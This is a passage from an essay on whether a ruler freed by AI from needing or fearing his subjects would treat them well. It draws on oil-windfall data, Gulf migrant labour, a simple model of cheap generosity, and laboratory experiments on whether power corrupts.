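Oil is a better test because a country can pump it with few workers. Some of the money plainly goes to the people in charge, but they don't disclose how much they steal. Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues (2017) measured it indirectly in *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, using confidential banking data on how much money residents of each country held in 17 havens, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, between 1977 and 2010. They looked at how these holdings changed when the world oil price changed. A government can decide how much oil to pump but usually has much less control over the price, so a jump in the price is roughly like a random windfall.

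When the price of oil doubled, secret bank deposits from oil-rich autocracies rose by 22 percent, or almost 1.5 percent of those countries' GDP. The same doubling raised the GDP of oil-rich countries by about 10 percent, so roughly 15 percent of the windfall seems to have ended up in secret accounts. Andersen and colleagues found no such effect in oil-rich countries that weren't autocracies.

The data show each depositor's country but not their identity, so some of this money could belong to businessmen. But haven deposits from autocracies started to rise a few quarters before elections, and rose more when the country produced oil, which makes politicians the likelier owners. The true amount may also be higher, because an official who owns a Swiss account through a company in Panama appears in the data as Panamanian.

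This is good evidence that checks on rulers reduce theft, but it is less clear what it implies about a ruler with no checks at all. Rulers hide money abroad because they might lose power and need it later, or because their subjects would be angry to see it spent at home. An unconstrained ruler has neither worry. He wouldn't need a Swiss account, since the whole treasury would already be his, and the 15 percent figure doesn't show what he would do with it.

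### Citizens and migrants

Oil-rich autocracies differ greatly in how they use their oil money. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat from the 1970s on. In Oman, under Sultan Qaboos, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, under Teodoro Obiang, the president's small circle kept the oil money for itself, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

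If the need for people's labour were all that mattered, both countries should look like Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. They expect an oil-rich ruler to keep the money for himself and his friends unless he thinks he needs to buy the public off. Qaboos took power in 1970, during a left-wing rebellion in Dhofar province. The explanation also fits events in 2011, when uprisings spread through the Arab world and the king of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending for his citizens.

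Drago and Laine accept this account and conclude that a ruler who is generous to keep the peace can stop once he has surveillance good enough to find every rebel and drones good enough to beat them. I think this is right if keeping the peace is his only motive. But Oman went on improving its clinics for decades after it defeated the Dhofar rebels. Perhaps Qaboos feared another revolt, or perhaps he liked being the sultan who modernised Oman. The mortality figures would look the same either way, but only the second motive would still give a ruler a reason to improve clinics once he had the drones and surveillance.

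The treatment of migrant workers complicates every version of the theory. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are only about a tenth of the population. They get free health care and schooling, help with housing and often a comfortable government job. Migrants do most of the building, cleaning and driving. Under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, a migrant's right to stay has traditionally depended on one employer, and human-rights groups have long documented confiscated passports, unpaid wages and dangerous work in the heat. Migrants still come because the pay is better than at home.

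So these rulers are generous to the people whose labour they could most easily do without, and much less generous to the people who keep the country running. A defender of Olson could say that nobody profits from investing in any one migrant, because an employer can replace him with another from abroad. That is fair, but it means people can be indispensable as a group and still have no bargaining power.

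The generosity towards citizens has at least two possible explanations. One is that citizens can revolt, whereas the state can deport migrants who cause trouble. Another is that citizens are the rulers' own people, who share their language, religion and family ties. AI could end the threat of revolt, but it wouldn't remove those ties. If fellow-feeling explains much of the generosity, citizens might keep their benefits under an unconstrained ruler while outsiders did badly, and most people would be outsiders to someone who ruled the whole world.

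Outside pressure, which an unconstrained ruler could ignore, seems to have mattered as well. In 2020, with the football World Cup two years away and foreign journalists paying attention, Qatar let most migrants change jobs without their employer's permission.

### When generosity costs almost nothing

The arguments so far are about whether spending money on people pays off as an investment. But people also spend money on things just because they want them. A ruler who wants his subjects to be fed might pay for it even if he gets nothing back, and a very rich ruler could do so without noticing the cost.

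Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a world in which AI does all the work and a few people own nearly everything. Scott Alexander agrees that cheap AI labour would remove a major pressure on states to serve their citizens. He also suggests that such a world might be so rich that even a tiny amount of redistribution and some private charity would let the poor "live like kings".

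Some arithmetic shows how tiny the amount could be. Suppose a ruler owns the world's entire output $Y$ and gives away $g$. He puts a weight $w$ on what others receive and $1-w$ on what he keeps, and he values money logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same to him. He then maximises

$$(1-w)\ln(Y-g) + w\ln g$$

and the answer is $g = wY$. He gives away exactly the share that matches the weight.

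If $w$ is 0.1 percent, the ruler keeps 99.9 percent of output and gives away the rest, which is selfish by almost anyone's standards. With today's output, everyone would get 0.1 percent of today's average income, and people would starve. But if output were 1,000 times today's, the 0.1 percent he gave away would equal all of today's output. Shared equally among today's population, it would give everyone about today's average income, roughly $14,000 a year.

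This reverses the result of the public-services model, in which the ruler's wealth made no difference because he spent money on people only to earn more. Here he cares about them slightly, and if his fortune is colossal, even slight care leads him to spend a lot on them.

The result depends on how quickly the ruler gets bored of extra wealth. With the same weight of 0.1 percent and the same thousandfold output, other assumptions about how he values an amount $x$ (whether he keeps it or gives it away) lead to very different gifts:

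| Value of an amount $x$ | Share he gives away | Gift per person, relative to today's average income |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| $\ln x$ | 0.1% | 100% |
| $-1/x$ | 3% | about 31 times |

The ruler in the bottom row tires of luxury quickly, so he has little reason not to be generous. The ruler in the top row always has a use for more, and each of his subjects gets about $14 a year. A ruler who wants a comfortable life is near the bottom of the table. One who wants to settle as many galaxies as possible is at the top or beyond it, because he can always spend another trillion on a ship.

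In the logarithmic case, the outcome also changes abruptly when the ruler's concern for others falls to zero. A ruler who gives other people's welfare a weight of 0.1 percent feeds the world, while one who gives it no weight lets the world starve, although the two might seem equally selfish to people who meet them. Sharing power among several people could provide a safeguard that a single ruler lacks, since one person with slight concern for others might be enough to prevent the starvation if the rest didn't object.

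### What billionaires give

Billionaires come closest to having more money than they can use. Forbes scores the 400 richest Americans by the share of their wealth they have given away, and on its recent lists most of those it scored had given less than 5 percent in their lifetimes. Forbes counts money only once it reaches a charity that will use it, so a donation to one's own foundation doesn't count until the foundation spends it.

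People usually cite such figures to show that billionaires are stingy, and many are, but the cheap-generosity argument requires very little generosity. A billionaire who has given away 1 percent of his fortune has given ten times the share in the example. Many people also give something in dictator games, experiments in which one person divides money with another who has no say. If the typical rich person is willing to give 1 percent, and the future is rich enough, nobody has to go hungry.

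I don't think this settles it, partly because much of the money goes to universities, hospitals and museums, often with the donor's name on the building. A man who gives 1 percent to his old college may put far less weight than that on strangers abroad. Billionaires can also deduct gifts from their taxes and enjoy being thanked, and some give to avoid press criticism for giving too little. A ruler who pays no tax and owns the newspapers would have fewer of these reasons to give.

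The variation in how much billionaires give matters as much as the average. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away almost all of his $8 billion and lived in a rented flat, while others have given next to nothing. Charities can survive on gifts from a few people like Feeney because there are many billionaires, but the subjects of an unconstrained ruler would depend on one person.

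### Hens

Factory farming is a harder test. People who are rich by historical standards have nearly total power over animals and could treat them better cheaply. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens. Most of the world's laying hens live in cages, many with about as much room each as a sheet of paper. Letting them walk around costs a few cents an egg. Many shoppers who could easily afford this, and who would say they dislike cruelty to animals, buy the cheaper eggs.

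On the logarithmic model, people who care even slightly about hens should pay a little to help them. In practice, shoppers often pay nothing extra. They don't see the cages, and each of them can think that one box of eggs makes no difference. A ruler whose concern for his subjects is this faint may never act on it.

But a ruler can decide how hens are kept for everybody with a single order, which makes him more like a voter than a shopper. In 2018, about 63 percent of Californian voters backed a measure that banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. In 2022, about 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming. The Swiss proposal went further and would have cost more, so the two results are consistent with voters being willing to pay a little for animals but not a lot. To a sufficiently rich ruler, even the larger cost might be small.

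The hens also resemble Leopold's rubber gatherers more than they resemble people whom nobody needs, because farmers cage them to get their eggs. If machines made better eggs for less money, farmers would stop breeding hens, and the cages would disappear even if nobody had become kinder. So factory farming shows how little weight people can put on others who are useful to them, but not that they would go out of their way to hurt creatures that had no use. Most people also think that a hen matters much less than a human being. Belonging to the same species as his subjects might restrain a human ruler, though it didn't restrain Leopold.

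### What money can't buy off

Wealth makes both generosity and cruelty cheap. If the ruler in the logarithmic example has a weight of 0.1 percent for feeding the world and another 0.1 percent for tormenting people who once opposed him, he can do both. He wouldn't even need the second budget, because locking up a few thousand people costs very little, and Stalin could already afford it. Poverty has rarely stopped rulers from persecuting their enemies, so making rulers richer doesn't protect those enemies.

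It does help with harms that come from greed, such as robbing peasants of their grain. But Olson thinks that most of autocracy's harm to society came from rulers' appetites for military power, international prestige and more territory, rather than from spending on palaces and shoes. Hobbes similarly writes elsewhere in *Leviathan* that kings who have made themselves secure find something new to want, such as fame from conquest, ease and sensual pleasure, or flattery for their skill in some art.

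A ruler who wants ease is no great danger to anyone. Wanting fame or flattery is different because both depend on other people. If he wants to stand far above everyone else, making them a thousand times richer doesn't bring him closer to that, but humiliating them might. Astral Codex Ten argues that people in a very rich world would compete mainly for prestige goods, such as land on Earth and ancient relics, and that this isn't an especially malign kind of inequality. I agree about the relics, but other people's submission is also one of the oldest prestige goods, and the land a ruler wants may have people living on it.

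A ruler's wish for admiration could also help his subjects. Hobbes included honour among the things a king gets from his people, and it may be the only one machines can't supply. Robots could praise a ruler, but he might not value praise from machines he had programmed. If he wants to be remembered as a great benefactor, he has a reason to be one. How he treats people would then depend on whether he cared more about deserving admiration or about punishing those who withheld it.

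Becoming richer does not remove a ruler's desire for revenge. A dictator who jails a journalist for mocking him will still resent the mockery after his income rises.

When a ruler has an ideology, caring about his subjects can lead him to treat them worse. A ruler who sincerely believes that his subjects will go to hell unless they give up their religion might give each of them a good house and ten times today's average income, but also take away their children to have them raised in what he considers the true faith. In the logarithmic model, a larger $w$ always gives people more of what the ruler thinks is good for them. If he is wrong about what that is, they would be safer with a ruler who cared about them less.

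## Does holding power make people behave worse?

A ruler who neither fears nor needs his subjects can treat them however he wants, so it matters whether holding power changes what he wants.

The historian Lord Acton thought that power makes people behave worse. In 1887 he wrote to Mandell Creighton, a fellow historian who he thought had judged the popes too leniently, that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". In the next line, which is quoted less often, he also made a claim about what sort of people have power. He wrote that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, and that authority makes them worse.

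If power makes people worse, a kind person who gained total control of a country would become less kind, and choosing the ruler carefully would give little protection. If power only reveals what people were already like, a kind ruler would stay kind, and she might do more good because nobody could stop her. The first claim would supply the missing premise in the argument that removing constraints leads to tyranny for almost any ruler, while the second would supply it only for some rulers.

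The two claims are hard to tell apart. Score behaviour so that positive numbers mean harming others and negative numbers mean helping them. Then suppose, with invented numbers, that power either adds one unit of harm to what anybody does or doubles whatever they would have done anyway:

| Person | Without power | With power, if it changes people | With power, if it reveals them |
|---|---|---|---|
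| Selfish | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Kind | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Only the kind person's behaviour distinguishes the two claims, because the selfish person behaves the same way under both. The average can mislead, since average harm rises under either claim in a group of three selfish people and one kind one.

Another problem is that people who gain power may already differ from those who don't. If a survey found that bosses lie more than clerks, the reason could be that liars are more likely to be promoted. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning power at random, which is why so much of the evidence comes from laboratories.

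### Approach and inhibition

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) presents the leading psychological theory of power. According to this theory, powerful people are surrounded by more rewards and fewer people who can interfere, which triggers *approach*, the tendency to go after good things. People without power face more threats and punishments, which trigger the opposite tendency, *inhibition*.

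Powerful people feel better, notice rewards, think quickly and automatically, and act with less restraint. Powerless people feel worse, watch for threats and for what others want, think carefully, and hold back. In a meeting, for example, a director might blurt out a half-formed idea while a trainee is still working out whether hers will annoy anyone.

Acting with less restraint doesn't always mean acting badly, since the director might blurt out praise for the trainee. On this theory, power changes a person's mood and caution, which releases inclinations she already had. The theory therefore combines parts of both claims. It is also partly about constraints, because Keltner and colleagues count freedom from interference among the causes.

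*The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory by pooling 1,712 effect sizes from two decades of research, covering 813 samples and 269,534 participants. It concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. Power was more strongly related to approach than to inhibition, and seemed to influence behaviour mainly through emotion.

With this many participants, the overall pattern is unlikely to be a fluke. But we can't tell from sample size alone whether power makes people lie or liars are more likely to be promoted. Some research on power has a similar problem because it measures how much power people already have, and cheerful people who chase rewards may be better at getting it.

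The pooled behaviour also includes good deeds. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder*, Sabey, the lead researcher on the largest test of the theory, links power to helping others and speaking up as well as to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. He thinks power mostly brings out tendencies people already have, and compares it to caffeine, which "enhances or ignites what would normally be there".

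Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled a smaller set of 261 effect sizes and separated having power from feeling powerful. People with more power tended to feel more powerful, and this feeling made them bolder. But having power also directly made people more inhibited, and the feeling explained their behaviour better than the power did. One possible reason for the inhibition is that a position of power usually comes with duties and scrutiny. An unconstrained ruler would be free of the scrutiny, so he might lack this source of caution, but he would still have to feel powerful for that feeling to make him bolder. Stalin had about as much power as anyone has ever had, yet if he was as frightened as some historians think, he wasn't the confident reward-seeker the theory describes.

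### Kipnis's supervisors

In 1972, David Kipnis ran one of the first experiments on whether power corrupts. According to MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), 28 business students supervised a worker from a distance. Half had powers such as giving raises, docking pay and transferring people, while the others could only talk.

The students with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in 16 percent of them. The students without powers relied on persuasion every time, but they had no other option, so the difference in attitudes is more interesting. Students with powers gave their workers lower ratings and were more likely to attribute the workers' effort to something external, such as pay. Only 35 percent of them wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79 percent of the others.

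With 14 students in each group, that last difference comes to about six people. Four decades later, MacLellan looked for a published replication and found none. In his own pilot study, an undergraduate thesis, students who had powers used them in only one attempt out of sixteen. Both studies were too small to settle whether Kipnis's result holds.

### Leaders with real money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues ran a much better experiment (*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, 2015). They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and picked 162 of them at random as leaders. Each leader played a version of the dictator game, deciding once how much to pay himself and his followers. The followers sat in the same room, but neither side knew who the other was.

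Bendahan and colleagues varied power in two ways. A leader had either one follower or three, and either three options or four. The payments were in points, with 100 points worth $5.60:

| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (four-option leaders only) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

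Leaders saw these options without the moral labels. In both antisocial options, the leader gains five points for every six that his followers together lose, so he makes the group poorer by enriching himself.

Among leaders with one follower and three options, the predicted rate of antisocial choices, counting both kinds, was 39 percent. It was 61 percent with three followers and three options, 59 percent with one follower and four options, and 78 percent with three followers and four options. Because a lottery assigned leaders to these conditions, those with the most power could have been greedier to begin with only by chance.

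Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts. In their model, a leader feels some discomfort for every step he takes beyond what society accepts, and power changes him by reducing that discomfort until the money outweighs it. But the extra power also came with a bigger temptation, and a leader might give in to that without having changed at all.

To see how, suppose a leader can gain $g$ points by making his followers lose $1.2g$. He cares about each point they lose $w$ times as much as about a point of his own, and he has a fixed reluctance $k$ to do anything shabby. He takes the money if

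$$g(1 - 1.2w) > k$$

If $w$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 40, he turns down the antisocial option, because its gain of 50 makes the left side 20, which is less than $k$. He accepts the very antisocial option, because its gain of 150 makes the left side 60, which is more than $k$. The larger offer changes his choice, but he is the same man in both cases, with the same $w$ and $k$.

The extra followers create a similar difficulty. When a leader takes 50 points, a single follower loses 60, but three followers lose only 20 each, or about a dollar. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person. They reply that this is also true of politicians who raid the treasury, since each taxpayer loses very little. That's a fair defence of the experiment's realism, but the rise from 39 to 61 percent could still come from the smaller loss to each follower and not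 from any effect of power on the leader's mind.

### Leaders who broke their own rule

Selfish leaders in the first experiment might have thought that the rules of the game made selfishness acceptable. Bendahan and colleagues ran a second experiment to rule this out. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked the students which option a responsible leader should choose. Only 3.33 percent named the antisocial option, and the researchers announced this result to everyone.

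The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions, in three stages of five. All began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 leaders chosen at random gained two more followers. In the third, they also gained a very antisocial option, which raised the leader's pay from 100 points to 250 and cut each follower's from 70 to 10. The other 96 leaders kept one follower and three options throughout. Points were worth less this time, at $2 per hundred.

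Among the business students acting as leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option beforehand, 47 percent of the low-power group never chose it in the later stages, compared with 19 percent of the high-power group. Extra power made leaders much more likely to break a rule they had just supported, but more than half of those without extra power broke it too.

At the start, high-power leaders had a predicted 20 percent chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage. This rose to 25 percent when they gained followers, an increase that could be due to chance ($p = 0.06$), and then to 39 percent when they gained the very antisocial option. For low-power leaders, it stayed at 13 to 15 percent throughout. Most of the rise among high-power leaders came when the temptation grew, as one would expect if they had always been willing to act selfishly for a large enough gain.

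Bendahan and colleagues also estimated how much power affected the growth of selfish choices over the three stages. The standardised coefficient, which is very roughly comparable to a correlation, was 0.54 in a simple model and 0.30 in a fuller one. The fuller model included personality and hormones and let the effect of power vary with honesty and testosterone, so the two figures measure slightly different things.

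The honesty result is the experiment's closest test of the kind person in the first table. Leaders had filled in a personality questionnaire weeks earlier, and those who scored high on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start. But extra power didn't affect them measurably less than it affected other leaders. Bendahan and colleagues wrote that honesty did not shield leaders from power's corrupting effect.

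This is evidence that power changes people, but the honest leaders didn't become as selfish as the others. Across all leaders, the correlation between honesty and selfish choices was −0.30 in the first stage and still −0.22 in the third. The sample of 168 leaders could also have been too small to detect a modest protective effect of honesty.

Another problem is that the experiment gave the default and prosocial options the same score. It could therefore detect kind leaders becoming selfish as they gained followers, but not kind leaders becoming more generous, which is what should happen if power reveals character.

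Extra power increased selfish choices more than twice as much among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. Testosterone levels were not randomly assigned, so something associated with them could explain the difference. Either way, the result suggests that power affects some people far more than others.

### A second laboratory

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used the game from the first Swiss experiment with students at another European university. They analysed 149 leaders. The table below compares the predicted rates of antisocial choices from Switzerland with the simple percentages from Giurge and colleagues' counts:

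| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

Leaders with a fourth option behaved much more selfishly in both experiments, but that option also offered them more money, so power may not be the only reason. Having more followers had a large effect in the first experiment but made no clear difference in the second, which casts doubt on the first result.

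Even this result was somewhat fragile. Giurge and colleagues had excluded 14 leaders whose sessions were too small to keep them anonymous. When they added most of these leaders back, the extra option no longer had a statistically significant effect. They suggest that leaders may behave better when they can identify their followers. If so, being in a small group of students who might recognise one another already constrained these leaders.

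The counts are also weak evidence of a benefit of power. The prosocial option took 10 points from the leader and gave each follower 20, so a leader with three followers could do three times as much good by giving up the same 10 points. Of the leaders with one follower, 34 percent chose it, compared with 44 percent of those with three. The difference could be due to chance, but it's in the direction one would expect if some people use power to help.

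Giurge and colleagues also looked for a change in how leaders think. After learning how many followers and options they had, but before choosing, leaders considered three unrelated dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. They then ranked the considerations most important to them. Their score was the percentage of these top considerations that were based on general principles of justice or the common good rather than on self-interest, approval or existing rules.

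Leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, or half a standard deviation. This is better evidence of a change in the person than any of the payment decisions, because nobody could make money from the doctor's dilemma. But the extra option made leaders more selfish with no clear effect on their reasoning, while the extra followers affected their reasoning with no clear overall effect on their selfishness. If power corrupts people by corrupting their moral reasoning, selfishness and reasoning should have changed together. Giurge and colleagues found some sign of an indirect link, but only in an analysis they chose after seeing the data.

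### Kind people with power

In *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power* (2001), Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh came closer to testing whether power makes kind people kinder. They used questionnaires to identify *communal* students, who cared about other people's needs, and *exchange-oriented* students, who expected a return for what they gave. Each student then divided some work between themselves and an absent partner. When they had power, exchange-oriented students left more of the work to the partner, while communal students took on more of it themselves.

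Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012) that power was associated with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak *moral identity*, but not among those with a strong one. Moral identity is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of himself.

Passing thoughts may matter as well as character. Lamprinakos, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Power can increase but also decrease cheating*, asked people to write down either favourable or unfavourable thoughts about cheating, then made them feel powerful or powerless. Feeling powerful increased cheating among those who had written favourable thoughts and reduced it among those who had written unfavourable ones. In one experiment, cheating meant exaggerating one's performance on a task to earn more money.

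Culture may matter too. In four studies with 447 participants in total, Cai, Guinote and Kou found that power was linked to more corruption among people with individualistic values and less among people with collectivist ones. British and Chinese samples showed the same contrast. But the studies are small, and Mao's rule in China shows that a collectivist culture doesn't reliably restrain a ruler.

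All of this fits the claim that power reveals character, but it conflicts with the Swiss result for honesty. If power amplifies character, honest leaders should have resisted it better than dishonest ones. One possible explanation is that honesty is the wrong trait to measure, because a leader in the dictator game can take the extra money without lying to anybody. Another is that people find it easier to be kind when chores are at stake than when money is.

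Both claims could also be partly true. In their review *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis write that power can profoundly change the people who hold it and also frees them to express themselves. In the terms of the first table, power might add a little harm to what everyone does and also magnify the differences between people. Power would then still make a very kind person behave better, but it might make a mildly kind person behave worse. No experiment so far is precise enough to show how kind a person would have to be for power to improve their behavior.

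### Results that failed

In many experiments on power, participants spent a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over someone, but were given no power themselves. Galinsky and colleagues (2003) introduced this task in *From power to action*. It is meant to make people feel powerful again. Galinsky and colleagues assumed that experiencing power has "metamorphic effects" on almost anyone, but it's doubtful that writing about a summer job as a lifeguard, for example, is enough to produce such effects.

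Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tried to repeat a finding that writing about a memory of power makes people much better at golf. Across 603 people, they found an effect on motor skill of about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 in the original experiments. The reason for the failure may matter beyond golf. In their first experiment, independent raters could easily tell the memories of power from the ordinary ones, but the people who wrote about power reported feeling hardly more in charge than the others (3.5 against 3.3 on a five-point scale).

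The task worked better in their second experiment, so it has some use. But participants can also guess what it's for and play along, which Giurge and colleagues tried to avoid by using real payments. Some of the evidence that power reveals character has the same weakness, because Lamprinakos and colleagues also used a version of this task.

A well-known result about empathy has also replicated poorly. In 2006, Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had just recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, which suggested that power stops people from taking another person's point of view. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reports mixed results, with an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (confidence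 interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean no effect. Many Labs 3, in which many universities ran the same set of experiments, found no evidence that power affects perspective-taking, and FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists the 2006 result as a failed replication. Bendahan and colleagues had cited the 2006 work as one reason to expect powerful people to overlook the harm they do. Their payment results don't depend on it, but their explanation of those results is weaker without it.

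Fraud is a further problem. In 2011, the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted inventing data, and investigators later found fabrication in dozens of his papers. He co-authored several widely cited papers on power, including ones linking it to hypocrisy and infidelity. The investigators didn't find fraud in all his papers, and his co-authors may have collected sound data themselves. But later researchers still cite these papers as part of a consistent pattern, and that pattern looks weaker without them.

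The Stanford prison experiment is the most famous study of power and one of the weakest. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo turned a Stanford basement into a mock prison and randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners. The guards humiliated the prisoners, made them do push-ups and restricted their use of the toilet, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks. He presented the results as proof that an ordinary person given a powerful role will abuse it.

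Thibault Le Texier studied the archives and interviewed participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that Zimbardo's team had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and hadn't told the guards that they were subjects too. The team had also taken many of its ideas from a mock prison that one of Zimbardo's students had run a few months earlier, and its records of the experiment were incomplete and biased. A guard who thought he was helping scientists create a harsh prison had a reason to be harsh even if power hadn't corrupted him.

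Even by Zimbardo's own account, only about a third of the guards were cruel, and a few did the prisoners small favours. The guards also worked for Zimbardo, who acted as the prison's superintendent, so they weren't rulers. At most, the experiment is evidence that a man in charge can find people to do unpleasant things for him. That matters for how much rulers' dependence on human cooperation has protected their subjects, but it doesn't show what power did to the man in charge.

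### From a few dollars to a country

The payment experiments resemble the case of an unconstrained ruler in one respect, because the followers couldn't refuse, retaliate or even find out who had underpaid them. Leaders therefore had no reason to take the money out of fear, but many took it anyway. This counts against the idea that a ruler will stop exploiting people as soon as he feels safe from them.

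But the leaders were students who held power for an hour or less, so the experiments can't show how power changes a ruler over years in office. They also got the job by lottery, whereas most rulers wanted it. Comparing leaders with one follower to leaders with three is a poor basis for guessing what would happen with a billion, especially since the second laboratory found no clear effect of having more followers.

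The stakes were low for followers as well as leaders. In the first experiment, even followers whose leaders picked the very antisocial option left with about a dollar more than they had brought. Taking most of someone's windfall is mean, but many people who would do that would never take that person's house. On the other hand, leaders behaved worse when they could gain more, and the ruler of a country can gain far more than the $8.40 at stake here.

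That comparison assumes that the ruler still wants money, which he might not if machines produced everything for him. The games weren't designed to detect other motives. Every option that hurt a follower also paid the leader, so a leader who enjoyed hurting people would have made the same choices as one who only wanted money. The results may help to explain why Mobutu stole, but not why his government tortured people. To study that, the experimenters would have had to let leaders hurt someone without being paid for it.

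## How do people treat those who cannot resist at all?

A ruler with obedient machines would have subjects who could neither refuse him nor hurt him. Psychologists and economists study a tiny version of this relationship with two games. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers to split some money with a recipient, and if the recipient refuses, both get nothing. The *dictator game* is the same, except that the recipient cannot refuse.

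Proposers in the ultimatum game usually offer close to half. They might do this because they want to be fair, or because they expect the recipient to refuse anything less. Only the desire to be fair would protect people who can't refuse.

### A weaker veto

To separate these motives, *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining* (van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf, 2004) used a variant called the delta game, in which a refusal multiplies both players' shares by a number $\delta$. If $\delta = 0$, refusal leaves both with nothing, as in the ordinary ultimatum game. If $\delta = 0.9$, both lose only a tenth of their shares, so a proposer who keeps 90 of 100 chips and meets a refusal still gets 81, more than the 50 he would get from an equal split. If $\delta = 1$, refusal has no effect, which makes this the dictator game.

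Before the game, students chose between several ways of dividing points with a stranger. Van Dijk and colleagues used these choices to classify 89 of them as prosocial and 71 as self-interested. All of them then acted as proposers, with these average offers out of 100:

| Proposer | Full veto ($\delta = 0$) | Weak veto ($\delta = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 45.8 | 31.7 |
| Prosocial | 48.4 | 44.8 |

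When recipients had a full veto, self-interested and prosocial proposers made indistinguishable offers. When the veto was weak, self-interested proposers cut their offers by almost a third, even though they expected recipients to be unhappy with the low offers. Prosocial proposers' offers fell only slightly, and that drop could be due to chance.

*In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior* similarly reports that people who lied to gain power gave less than others did to recipients who couldn't refuse, but raised their offers when recipients had a veto.

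### From little power to none

Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, also studied recipients with no power. As in the earlier experiment, proposers offered less as the balance of power shifted towards them, but their offers rose again when recipients were completely powerless.

Handgraaf and colleagues explain this by a change in how proposers see the situation. Proposers still bargain with a recipient who has a little power, and they see the recipient's weakness as an opportunity. But when the recipient has no power and depends on them entirely, they feel responsible for that person. An earlier experiment by van Dijk and Vermunt fits this explanation. According to *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, they found that proposers felt a stronger obligation to share fairly in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game.

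If rulers respond in the same way, they might treat workers harshly while strikes are a minor nuisance, then treat them better once machines have made strikes useless. The recipients in the experiment didn't expect this, and they wanted more power, especially when the alternative was having none.

The rise is relative to the low offers that people with a little power received. In most experiments, powerless people still do worse than people with a full veto. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, a larger repeat of a different power experiment from that period, confirmed only some of the original results and found considerably smaller effects.

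The proposers also had no history with the recipients. A ruler who has just put down a rebellion may feel no responsibility for the survivors, even though they are now helpless.

### Making resistance easier

In most real cases, people resist a ruler together, and each would prefer that someone else take the risk. In *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, Gordon and Puurtinen (2025) built this problem into an ultimatum game with 256 students in Finland.

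Each group of one proposer and three recipients played 20 rounds together without knowing who the others were. The proposer divided 100 points each round and had to give each recipient at least 10, so he could keep at most 70. From the third round, recipients could each put up to 10 points into a pot. The more they put in, the more likely the proposer was to lose everything he had kept that round. Recipients didn't get back what they had put in, but they kept the rest of their points whether or not the proposer lost his.

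Gordon and Puurtinen varied how much recipients had to contribute to the pot to succeed. In the easy condition, one determined recipient had a good chance of succeeding alone. In the hard condition, all three had to contribute nearly the maximum. In the impossible condition, there was no pot, so the recipients could not resist.

| Resistance | Proposer kept | Each recipient received | Success rate of resistance, over all rounds where it was possible |
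|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2 | 21.9 | 38% |
| Medium | 37.4 | 20.9 | 16% |
| Hard | 47.6 | 17.5 | 2% |
| Impossible | 48.8 | 17.1 | – |

An equal split would have given everyone 25. Proposers came closest to that split when resistance was easy, although only the difference between the easy and impossible conditions is statistically clear.

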